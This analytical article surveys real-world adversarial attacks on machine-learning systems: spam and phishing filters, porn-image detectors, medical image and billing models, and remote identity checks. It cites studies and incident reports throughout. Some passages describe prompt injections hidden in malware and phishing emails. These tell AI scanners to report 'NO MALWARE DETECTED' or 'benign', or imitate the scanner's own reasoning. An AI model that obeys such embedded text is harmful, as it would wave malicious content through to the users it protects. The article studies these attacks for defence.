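Suppose half of all mail is spam and the filter blocks a message if the odds that it is spam are above 1. A message with "prize" and "claim" has odds of 20 × 5 = 100, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other three words, the odds fall to 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the message gets through with the offer still in it.

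Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the contest as a game between the filter and the spammer. They used the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into a sum. The spammer then looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap between the message's score and the blocking threshold:

$$\min \sum_i W_i\,\delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \Delta_i\,\delta_i \ge \text{gap}$$

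Wᵢ is the cost of change i, Δᵢ is how much the change lowers the score, and δᵢ is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. In the example, the gap is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. "Meeting" lowers the score by 2.3 and the other two good words lower it by 1.6 each, so the spammer needs all three. Misspelling "prize" in a way the filter has never seen would lower the score by 3.0, and the spammer would then need only "meeting" to close the gap.

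But a misspelled offer may put buyers off, and any lost sales are part of the cost of the disguise. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer doesn't disguise a message if the cheapest disguise would cost more than the message would earn. The model assumes that the spammer knows all the filter's probabilities, which they admit is unlikely.

Spammers were evading filters before researchers wrote down the theory. Dalvi and colleagues wrote in their introduction that spammers had "soon learned to fool" naive Bayes filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When developers adapted the filters, spammers moved on to new tricks. A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called the good-word attack one of the most common techniques.

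Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy. Both methods add up a weight for each word, but they learn the weights differently. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because spammers had padded so many messages with random words that these words had become a sign of spam.

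Choosing the words more carefully worked better. The table shows how many words a spammer had to add to get half the blocked spam through. The ranges come from four collections of ordinary English, including news articles and online discussions.

| Words added | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Made things worse | Made things worse |
| Words common in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
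| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |

These attacks needed no feedback from the filter, but 30 words were enough when the attacker had it. Lowd and Meek started with one message that the filter blocked and one that it accepted, then changed one word at a time until the filter's decision flipped. This gave them a message that the filter only just classed as spam. They could then test any dictionary word by adding it to that message, and the word was a good one if the message got through.

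The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but feedback was especially dangerous for it because it relied more heavily on a few words. Its strongest good word provided 63% of what a typical blocked email needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes, and a spammer who could test words one by one could find that word.

The good-word attack already existed, but the researchers showed how to do it with far fewer words. In Lowd and Meek's early tests, frequent retraining worked well as a defence. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to ignore common words and give little weight to any word that an attacker could easily guess a person uses. This would probably make "meeting" useless to the spammer in the example.

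### Phishing pages that imitate well-known brands

A phishing email often links to a web page that imitates a bank or a shop, and a separate filter may check that page. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe one such filter, at a security company they call Sigma, in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* Neural networks compare each page with the real websites of brands that Sigma tracks. If a page strongly resembles PayPal's website but isn't part of it, the system blocks it. If a page resembles none of the brands' websites, the system lets it through, since it may belong to a company Sigma doesn't track. Pages in between go to human analysts, and users can still open them in the meantime because Sigma wants to avoid false alarms.

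Phishers can therefore benefit from making imperfect copies. Blurring the logo makes a page less like the original, which helps it get past the detector but may make the victim suspicious. Suppose a perfect copy gets past the detector 5% of the time and fools 40% of the people who see it, while a copy with a blurred logo gets past 50% of the time and fools 10%. The perfect copy succeeds in 2% of cases (0.05 × 0.4) and the blurred one in 5% (0.5 × 0.1), so the phisher does better with the blurred logo.

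Real phishers manipulate images to evade detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 evasive phishing pages from the roughly 9,000 pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain in July 2022, and published the screenshots. Phishers had blurred, altered or left out logos, and had cropped or masked other images. These changes require only ordinary image-editing software.

Draganovic and colleagues' figure of "over 9k" evasions in one month probably overstates the number of deliberate attempts, because a detector can misclassify an unusual page that nobody designed to evade it. The sample of 100 shows which tricks phishers use, but it is too small to show how common those tricks are among phishing pages.

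Draganovic and colleagues then tested whether pages like these deceive people. Sigma gave them hundreds of screenshots from late 2022 of pages that its detector could not classify confidently and its analysts had confirmed as phishing. The researchers showed some of these to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. They chose brands the participants would know, such as Netflix and Amazon. None of the 17 earlier user studies they reviewed had used pages that got past a deployed machine-learning detector.

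Some well-made pages deceived almost everyone, including people with IT expertise, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. Although most of the pages Sigma supplied were poorly made, the better ones show that a phisher can sometimes fool both the detector and the victim. These pages reached level four of the evidence scale in the sense that the system failed to block them, but the study doesn't show whether any led to a theft.

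An imperceptible perturbation could be more useful on a phishing page than in a spam email. In the example, a page that got past the detector 50% of the time and still looked perfect would succeed in 20% of cases, four times as often as the page with the blurred logo. Draganovic and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues, who fooled researchers' logo detectors with such changes. But a phisher would need to know a lot about the target's detector. There may also be easier ways to keep a page looking the same. The winners of the 2021 phishing contest did so with tricks they had seen in real attacks.

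### Malware and the Cylance bypass

Attackers can pad a program much as they pad a spam email in a good-word attack. In 2019, researchers got malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning, by adding harmless-looking text to malicious files. The text made the model more likely to classify the files as legitimate, and it didn't affect how the programs ran because they never used it.

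According to NIST, criminals didn't adopt the method. It targeted one company's product, while a packer can disguise malware from many products. There is also no public record of criminals using the altered bytes that misdirected Gmail's file router in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

Malware authors have tried to influence scanners that use language models. The trade publication IT Brew reports that in June 2025 Check Point Research described malware containing an instruction for AI-based security tools to respond "NO MALWARE DETECTED". This prompt injection can work only on a tool that passes the text to a language model, because a traditional scanner would treat the text as a few more bytes in the file. IT Brew gives no example of a tool that obeyed, so the case stays at level three.

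### Altered pornographic images

The most detailed study of adversarial examples in real use concerns advertising for pornography. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images in 2018 from two Chinese sites that ban pornography, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Advertisers altered explicit pictures to get them past automatic filters and posted them with a web address, a contact name or a QR code, usually to promote pornographic apps and websites.

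The researchers built a detector called Malèna to find these images. It first looks for text or a QR code, because an advertisement without contact details is useless. It then finds the people in the picture and examines each one separately, so that changes elsewhere in the image have less effect. An advertiser can't hide everything, since the picture still has to attract customers.

Malèna found 4,353 altered images that had fooled at least one of four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. Yuan and colleagues sorted the alterations into seven types:

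| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture, for example with a sticker | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotating it | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring it | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changing the colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture, such as a brick wall | 132 | 3.0% |
| Making it partly transparent and laying it over another picture | 46 | 1.0% |

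The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several methods, and 816 of them used at least three.

These methods remove or obscure details that detectors rely on. Converting a picture to greyscale removes the colour of skin, while noise and blurring make edges harder to find. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues applied five of the methods to 250 unaltered pornographic images and ran Google's and Yahoo's detectors on the results. With the right settings, all five methods made the detectors less reliable. Rotating a picture by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, but rotating it by 45 degrees made it much harder to detect, which an advertiser could discover by trial and error. The researchers suggest that the training data may not have included pictures at such angles.

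Of the 4,353 images, 35.6% got past all four detectors, and the best detector, Yahoo's, caught only 39.7%. These figures exaggerate how badly the detectors worked in general, because the researchers left out altered images that all four caught. In a test on 500 images, 9% of those Malèna flagged were not altered advertisements, and it missed 15% of the actual altered advertisements.

Yuan and colleagues also inspected the images for adversarial examples in the narrow sense, meaning images that looked almost unaltered but still fooled all four detectors, and found none. To check whether Malèna would have found such images, they used a well-known gradient-based method to generate 200 against Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, but Malèna caught 196. The researchers concluded that the advertisers were probably choosing from familiar alterations, not using gradients.

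Advertisers apparently didn't try computed attacks, most likely because noise and stickers worked well enough. Lack of access doesn't fully explain it, because Yahoo had already released its model publicly and anyone could have computed attacks on it. Those attacks might not have transferred to Tieba and Weibo, which may have used other models, but advertisers had a commercial reason to try them.

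Crude alterations are also easy to repeat. The largest campaign used 1,325 images between April and July 2018, and 1,238 of them were versions of a single picture. The campaign's 1,314 accounts may have been harder to replace than its pictures. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts used across all campaigns, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

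The advertisers also had to keep the contact details usable. They altered some QR codes so that ordinary software couldn't read them but WeChat, an app their customers were likely to use, still could. ZBar, a common scanner, couldn't read 595 of 1,430 QR codes that still worked in WeChat.

The evidence comes mainly from Chinese sites. A smaller search of Twitter found six such images among 80,000, or 0.0075%, compared with 0.11% in the Chinese sample. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, where sites regularly remove pornography. This fits the payoff explanation, since an advertiser has no reason to disguise a picture that a site would leave up. The detectors are from 2018, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well current filters work.

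### Phishing emails padded with hidden text

Good-word attacks are now common in phishing emails, and some target filters that use language models. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes more than a million phishing emails that the security company had detected since April 2026. The recipient sees an urgent offer of reward points or a gift card. The email also contains hidden, harmless text, such as random stories and project notes, that often uses words like "puppy", "training" and "book". According to Barracuda, these words are meant to offset suspicious ones such as "rewards" and "expires".

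The senders hide the text with the code that controls an email's appearance. They can shrink the text to nothing, move it thousands of pixels off the screen or cut the visible area to zero. Some emails combine several methods in case a security tool undoes one of them. Senders also put invisible characters inside suspicious phrases, so that the recipient reads "Your password expired" but a filter searching for that exact phrase doesn't find it. Spammers had done something similar two decades earlier with punctuation, which recipients could see.

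*Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, published in May 2026 by Bertiger and Wescott of the email-security company Sublime, describes two more examples. A fake warning about cloud storage hid the text of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size letters. A fake message about health insurance hid a scene from a romance novel in text almost the same colour as the background. Copying a newsletter is much like Lowd and Meek's attack without feedback, because the sender uses mail that other filters have accepted to guess what a new filter will accept.

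The hidden text doesn't contain any instructions, so although Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, it is closer to a good-word attack, in which the attacker tries to outweigh the evidence of phishing. The main difference is that a language model interprets words in context, so 400 words of fiction might change its answer or have no effect. Naive Bayes gives each word a fixed weight, so a spammer who knows the weights can calculate how many good words to add.

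Modern filters also check things that padding can't change. Sublime's system caught both emails, and Bertiger and Wescott say the signals for the first included suspicious links and a sender who had never written to the recipient. When IT Brew asked Wescott about the tactic, he said, "We did not see it work," though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen different cases that week. Barracuda gives no success rate for its million emails.

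Some evidence suggests that hidden text can affect parts of a filter. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* covers emails that the security group monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. One was an English phishing email with hidden French words, which Talos says confused Microsoft's language detection. Talos doesn't show that the hidden words got the email delivered.

Cisco Talos also tested the method by giving GPT-4o mini, a small language model, the full code of a phishing email and asking about the message's intent and sentiment. A little hidden text changed the sentiment from "neutral" to "positive" and the intent from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". The change in intent could matter because a request for action is a common sign of phishing. But Talos tested only one email on one small model, without the other checks a filter would normally make, so this is level-one evidence.

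A filter can remove hidden text before a language model reads the email, or compare the email's code with what the recipient would see. Blocking every email with hidden content would cause too many false alarms. Companies hide tracking images in ordinary marketing emails, and many emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers, only one of which is visible. Still, Talos found hidden content far more often in spam and phishing than in legitimate mail, so a filter can use it as one sign of an attack.

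Other phishers have given the scanner instructions. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports on a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025. Its hidden text included irrelevant comments in several languages and an instruction to "LLM" to classify the email as "benign". Scholten and Filar's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) describes a more elaborate attempt that Sublime had caught. The email contained a fake link to a shared document and, below it, text that imitated data from the user's browser. Part of this text was in the first person, as if the AI scanner had written it, and said that the scanner ignored any embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the sender wanted the scanner to treat this text as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link.

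Bertiger and Wescott say that the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines accounts for less than 1% of what they see, and suggest that developers already defend against it. Padding also helps the sender because it can work on older filters as well as on language models, and because a newsletter looks less suspicious than an order to approve the email.

The companies that reported these emails all sell protection against them, and they mostly see the attacks they catch, so some attacks may have succeeded even though Wescott saw none that did. A million padded emails don't show that the method works either, because AI can write a different harmless story for each message at almost no cost. A phisher might keep adding the stories even if they helped only once in 10,000 emails.

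## Medicine: a predicted early target

In medicine, the theory of adversarial attacks came before their use, whereas spammers were evading filters before researchers had a theory of how to do it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) argued that medicine might be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, made the case to doctors and policymakers, calling health care "a plausible ground zero" for adversarial examples in real-world practice.

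### Why medicine looked like an easy target

The potential payoff was very large. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Under "fee for service", doctors and hospitals bill an insurer for each procedure, using codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments. Some practise upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than they provided.

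Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring a model to confirm a diagnosis before paying. They described a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer had used a model to check pictures of each patient's skin, such a dermatologist could have altered the pictures so that the model always approved surgery.

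Other parties would have a motive too. An insurer that had to cover eye surgery whenever a model found serious disease could alter the images of mild cases. Drug companies could have even more at stake. One study put the median revenue of a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval. If regulators let a model measure the tumours in a clinical trial, a company could alter the scans taken after treatment.

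The preprint also listed weaknesses that would help an attacker:

- Specialists often disagree about a diagnosis. If an attacker alters only borderline cases, a doctor who reviews them may not see anything wrong.
- Medical images have standard positions and exposures, so a perturbation doesn't have to work in changing light or from different angles.
- Most published models were based on one of a few networks already trained on ordinary photographs, which makes transfer attacks easier.
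- Hospitals exchange data poorly. Five companies supplied about half the market for electronic records and hundreds supplied the rest, with no common way to verify that a file was unchanged.
- Hospital software is slow to change. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a set of disease codes from 1978, although a new edition had come out in 1990.
- Many people handle an image before it reaches a model, and any of them could alter it.

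### How a perturbed image could pass an identity check

A fraudster who needs a picture of skin cancer could simply submit another patient's, but an insurer might detect this because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare the new picture with earlier ones of the patient named in the claim. It could also search its files for other pictures of the person shown, in case the fraudster had used them before under another name.

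A perturbed image could pass both checks because it still shows the right patient. The attacker computes a change to mislead the diagnostic model, but the change is too small to remove the details that identify the patient.

A better check is to store a hash, a short code calculated from the file, as soon as the camera takes the picture. If someone later alters even one pixel, the file's hash no longer matches the stored one. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that an eye doctor could get around this check too by sticking a computed pattern on the camera's lens, so that the original file would already contain the attack. They tested such patterns only by adding them to digital images.

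### The experiments on eye, chest and skin images

Finlayson and colleagues built three models from public data. One was for detecting diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer to a specialist, another for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the third for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. All three used ResNet-50, a standard image network, which the researchers trained further on medical images.

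For the imperceptible attacks they used projected gradient descent (PGD), with 20 steps and a limit of 0.02 on the change to any pixel. In the white-box tests they computed the attack on the target model itself. In the black-box tests they computed it on a separately trained model with the same architecture. They also computed visible patches that could be added to any image. These are the accuracies in the 2019 version of the preprint:

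| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each model had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 0% means the attack reversed every one. The last row is a control, in which the researchers pasted a patch made from an image that the model confidently assigned to the wrong class. This reduced accuracy far less, so the computed patches didn't succeed merely by covering part of the picture.

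The black-box results are less impressive than they look because the attacker knew the target's architecture. In tests by Alecci and colleagues, computed attacks mostly failed when the architectures differed. The models are also from 2018, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems hospitals use today.

### Tests on newer medical models

More recent models have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) trained and tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, on written questions about eight kinds of medical image. The model answered 95.43% of the test questions correctly, but only 26.07% after a PGD attack on the images. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 32.9% on eye photographs, from 92.2% to 23.5% on X-rays, and from 96.8% to 23.5% on skin images.

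Adversarial training helped a great deal. A version of the model trained on attacked images was 92.77% accurate on ordinary images and 82.27% accurate under attack. However, the only attack used in testing was PGD, the same kind used in training.

The robust model was 2.66 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images and 56.2 points more accurate on attacked ones. If all errors did equal harm, it would be the better choice when more than about 4.5% of images were attacked. But in medicine an ordinary error can kill a patient, while a fraudulent image may cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. If errors on ordinary images were 100 times as harmful as errors on attacked ones, the robust model would be worthwhile only if more than about 83% of images were attacked. Finlayson and colleagues called this trade-off an ethical problem, because protecting a model against attack could mean more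 wrong diagnoses for honest patients.

New evidence also supports the argument about shared models. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied large models of tissue images that other developers use as a base for diagnostic tools. They computed one faint pattern using a single model and added it unchanged to new images. The pattern also worked on other models, reducing Virchow2's accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%. An attacker could reuse such a pattern with almost no extra effort.

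Attacks can also leave the diseased area unchanged. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, altered only the background of 1,000 medical images, using public models to compute the changes. They had a language model score how well each attack produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The attack scored 0.74 against a small open model but only 0.46 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

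Written instructions may work better than computed changes. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tried both on images of confirmed cancers. For prompt injection, they put instructions in the text or the image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Model | Transfer attack | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
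| GPT-5 | 44% | 57% |
| MedGemma | 37% | 38% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 48% |

Computed attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time with white-box access to MedGemma, a medical model from Google. The study used only 18 cases, so small differences between models mean little, but prompt injection did much better against both Claude models. None of these studies tested attacks on a system that a hospital was using.

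### The limits of the prediction

Finlayson and his co-authors were more cautious than the phrase "ground zero" suggests. When the *Science* article came out, Finlayson, its lead author, answered likely objections in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). He asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care and answered, "Nowhere close!" He worried more about other problems, such as models that fail on a new group of patients.

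Finlayson described attacks on medical images as hypothetical. He couldn't find any insurers or regulators that used image models to approve payments or treatments, though he expected some to do so later. The US Food and Drug Administration did not approve a diagnostic system that worked without a doctor's interpretation until 2018.

He also doubted that many doctors would submit an obviously fraudulent image. They might be more willing to rotate a picture or choose the most favourable of several. A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, so choosing the angle that gets a more favourable result from a model is hard to call fraud. He thought it unlikely that people would use these attacks to hurt patients, and noted that few seemed motivated to hack pacemakers, although this had been possible for more than a decade.

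Insurance claims were the more immediate risk because insurers already used machine learning to process them, and doctors and hospitals already adjusted their claims to get them approved. Finlayson and colleagues cited the Endocrine Society's website, which advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. A doctor who followed this advice would submit only accurate codes but leave out another accurate one to avoid a rejection.

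### Whether anyone has attacked a medical image model

None of the works cited here documents a confirmed attack on an image model in clinical use. However, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026) claims that someone manipulated chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England for about six weeks, causing an AI system to misclassify some of them. The website doesn't name the trust, and no other source cited here supports its account. If the account is true, the incident would be the clearest case so far of the kind of attack Finlayson and colleagues predicted.

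Trade articles can make research look like crime. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026) covers a security session at a European radiology congress that presented "real-world cases". One example is an abdominal scan with a hidden instruction to say that the organ looked healthy, but the accompanying illustration comes from a research paper. Another example, a phishing email that forced a county's health service to work on paper for months, didn't need to fool a medical model.

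These attacks are probably rare, though the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of that, since they would be hard to notice. If no insurer pays on the basis of an image model, fooling the model earns nothing, however easy it is. Doctors also have much more to lose than spammers. Suppose a dermatologist earns $300 from an unnecessary procedure and would lose $2 million in future income if caught altering images. A 0.015% chance of getting caught, or about one in 6,700, would cancel the gain. The insurer knows who submitted the claim, and the image may stay on file for years.

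Fraudsters can now also generate a fake image instead of perturbing a real one. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes without being told to look for them. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85%.

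A newly generated X-ray wouldn't match any image in an insurer's files, so it could pass a search for reused pictures. It might still fail a comparison with the patient's earlier X-rays. The study's leader warned that someone could use a fake fracture in a lawsuit, where there might be no earlier X-ray to compare it with. The study doesn't describe an actual fraud, but it weakens the argument that fraudsters would need computed perturbations once insurers began checking for swapped images.

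### AI on both sides of medical billing

Both sides now use AI for medical claims. In many US hospitals, an "AI scribe" listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the notes. Another tool assigns billing codes based on the notes and laboratory reports. A commentary published by HLTH (2026) says that most doctors don't see the final codes and that claims often go out without their involvement.

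Gale (2026) reports in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* that insurers use AI to audit claims and deny payment. Some hospital managers say they adopted AI in response. An executive at UNC Health told HealthLeaders, a trade publication, that insurers had been "a little ahead" and that hospitals were catching up.

PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026. The hospital company HCA Healthcare expects to save about $400 million, partly by automating billing and related work.

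Hospitals that use AI scribes have recorded more diagnoses. According to DHInsights, clinicians at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that insurers use to measure a patient's risk. They also recorded 11% more "work units", a measure of the work done in a visit. At Texas Oncology, diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

These increases don't show that anyone cheated. Doctors often leave out conditions they have treated, and a scribe may record them. Hospitals also have other reasons to use scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.

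The two sides disagree about how much of the increase is justified. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports an estimate by Blue Health Intelligence, a company linked to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, that more aggressive practices enabled by AI had added about $2.3 billion to health spending. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such accusations unsubstantiated. Both organisations represent groups with a financial stake in the dispute.

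HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* describes two analyses from March 2026 that found records describing sicker patients without a matching change in treatment. Neither attributed this to AI. The trend is older than AI scribes. The US health department's inspector general found that the number of Medicare hospital stays billed at the highest severity rose almost 20% between 2014 and 2019.

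Some insurers have responded without waiting for proof. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many claims for more complex visits by one payment level unless the notes clearly support the higher level. This gives hospitals a reason to write notes that pass the insurer's check, whether or not their original codes were correct.

### Fraud, optimisation and adversarial attacks

A claim can be fraudulent without being an adversarial example, and the reverse is also possible. Fraud depends on whether someone deliberately deceived the insurer, while an adversarial example, even in the broad sense, has to be aimed at a model. Some invented cases show the difference:

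| What the doctor or hospital does | Fraud? | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|
| Bills for a test that nobody performed, without considering how the insurer checks claims | Yes | No |
| Uses a scribe that records a condition the doctor treated but forgot to note | No | No |
| Leaves out a true code because an insurer's model wrongly rejects claims that include it | Perhaps not | Arguably |
| Tries false codes until one gets past a fraud-detection model | Yes | Yes |
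| Perturbs a picture of a harmless mole so that a model calls it cancer | Yes | Yes, in the narrow sense |

The third case is the hardest to classify. The doctor's omission produces a wrong output if the insurer had a good reason to reject the claim, but it corrects the model's mistake if the insurer should have paid. Finlayson considered this kind of behaviour an adversarial attack, though "a fairly boring one from a technical point of view".

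A large hospital has better access to an insurer's model than most attackers have to their targets, because every claim it submits is a query the insurer has to answer. Suppose there are two truthful ways to code the same kind of visit, and the insurer rejects 20% of claims coded the first way and 12% of those coded the second. The hospital would need about 330 claims of each type to detect the difference reliably, which would take about a week at 100 such visits a day. If each visit is worth $200, switching from the first code to the second would bring in an extra $1,600 a day, or $400,000 over 250 working days. None of the claims would look suspicious, because the patients and treatments are real.

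Some evidence suggests that hospitals want to do this. In 2019, Finlayson wrote that some were already investing heavily in software to optimise billing, and that hospitals spent up to $99,000 per doctor per year on billing. Axios quotes a speaker who described an "AI arms race" in which hospitals adopt tools that optimise billing and insurers adopt tools to "fight back". But none of the works cited here shows a hospital systematically testing an insurer's model or computing an attack on it. A tool that maximises payment under published billing rules would produce much the same rise in codes.

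### What regulators can see

Enforcement is unlikely to show whether the prediction was right, because billing cases depend on whether the patient's record supports the codes and can be decided without establishing whether anyone fooled a model. Insurers have also been accused of upcoding. The American Hospital Association cites a March 2026 settlement between an insurer and the US Department of Justice over alleged upcoding, and a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

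Finlayson and colleagues didn't want regulators to block medical AI until it could resist attacks, since that could deprive patients of useful tools. They also warned that rules written too early might address the wrong threat. They suggested extending existing laboratory rules to require a hash of medical data when it is captured.

A hash would help with images but not with a misleading set of true codes. To check the codes, an auditor would need to know what happened during the visit. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that some AI tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits health-care providers' ability to check the tools independently. Without a recording, an auditor who finds an extra diagnosis may have only the AI's notes to compare it with.

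## Identity checks and payment fraud

Criminals have fooled remote identity checks, made money from it and gone to prison. None of the works cited here shows this happening with medical image models. Banks, tax offices and benefits agencies use these checks to confirm applicants' identities online. Applicants usually complete them at home on their own phones, so a fraudster can control much of what the system receives.

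### How a remote identity check works

A typical check has three parts. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software reads the text and looks for signs of forgery. A face-recognition model then compares the portrait on the document with a selfie. Finally, a liveness test checks whether a living person is in front of the camera, for example by having them blink or turn their head, or by looking for the glare and flat surface of a screen.

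For the face match, the model turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two pictures of the same person should have similar embeddings. A common way to compare embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The system accepts the match if the score s is above a threshold. In an invented example with two numbers per picture, the portrait on a victim's document is (0.8, 0.6), the victim's selfie is (0.6, 0.8), and a fraudster's selfie is (0, 1). The victim's selfie scores 0.96 and the fraudster's scores 0.6, so a threshold of 0.9 separates them.

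To pass with their own face, the fraudster would have to raise the score from 0.6 to 0.9, which is the kind of problem gradient-based attacks solve. A fraudster who has a photo of the victim can submit that instead. It will score about 0.96, which is a correct match because the photo does show the victim. The fraudster then only has to make it appear that the victim is physically present.

Fraudsters can attack a liveness test in two ways. In a presentation attack, they put something false in front of the camera, such as a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's signal with a video the camera never recorded. An injected video has no glare or screen edges for the liveness test to find. The defence, injection attack detection, checks where the video came from as well as what it shows.

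The table uses invented figures for a fraudster who has a forged document and a photo of the victim. It treats the three tests as independent.

| Attack | Passes document check | Passes face match | Passes liveness test | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video on a screen | 60% | 95% | 20% | 11% |
| The same, with a perturbation that improves the face match | 60% | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| Video that replaces the camera's signal | 60% | 95% | 60% | 34% |

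Replacing the signal triples a fraudster's chances, while perturbing the face hardly improves them. However, *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) points out that earlier research tested whether the face models could resist adversarial attacks and paid less attention to the rest of the verification procedure.

### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

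The best-documented injection attack began in 2018. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* bases its account on statements by prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district. Two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, bought personal information and high-definition photos on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photos into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. The government's tax platform required a live picture but received one of these videos instead, and one suspect said the system accepted it as live.

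Once the pair had passed the check, their shell company could issue fake tax invoices, which clients could use as evidence of purchases they had never made. Prosecutors valued the invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). A sum of $77 million is given as the pair's gain in both MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and the paper by Raff and colleagues, but it appears to be the value printed on the invoices. People who sell fake invoices normally receive only a fraction of that value. At a hypothetical fee of 2%, Wu and Zhou would have earned 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, which fits the newspaper's description of "millions of yuan".

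The prosecutors announced the case against Wu and Zhou in January 2021. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), an article on the Shanghai news site Xinmin, covers a later press conference where the same office described what is probably the same case, without names or sums. The people who made the videos had also helped others get past checks in apps for government services, payments and security. They were found criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information, but the article does not report their sentences.

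Other criminals were using similar methods at the time. *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK* (Wang, 2023) mentions two young men who got past a bank's face recognition in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (新华视点, 2022), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a gang that police in Hefei broke up in April 2021. The gang made animated face videos for people who wanted to register phone cards under false names. A suspect said the videos cost 2 to 10 yuan each, at most about $1.50, because they were easy to make.

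### Wigs, blinking videos and a face swap

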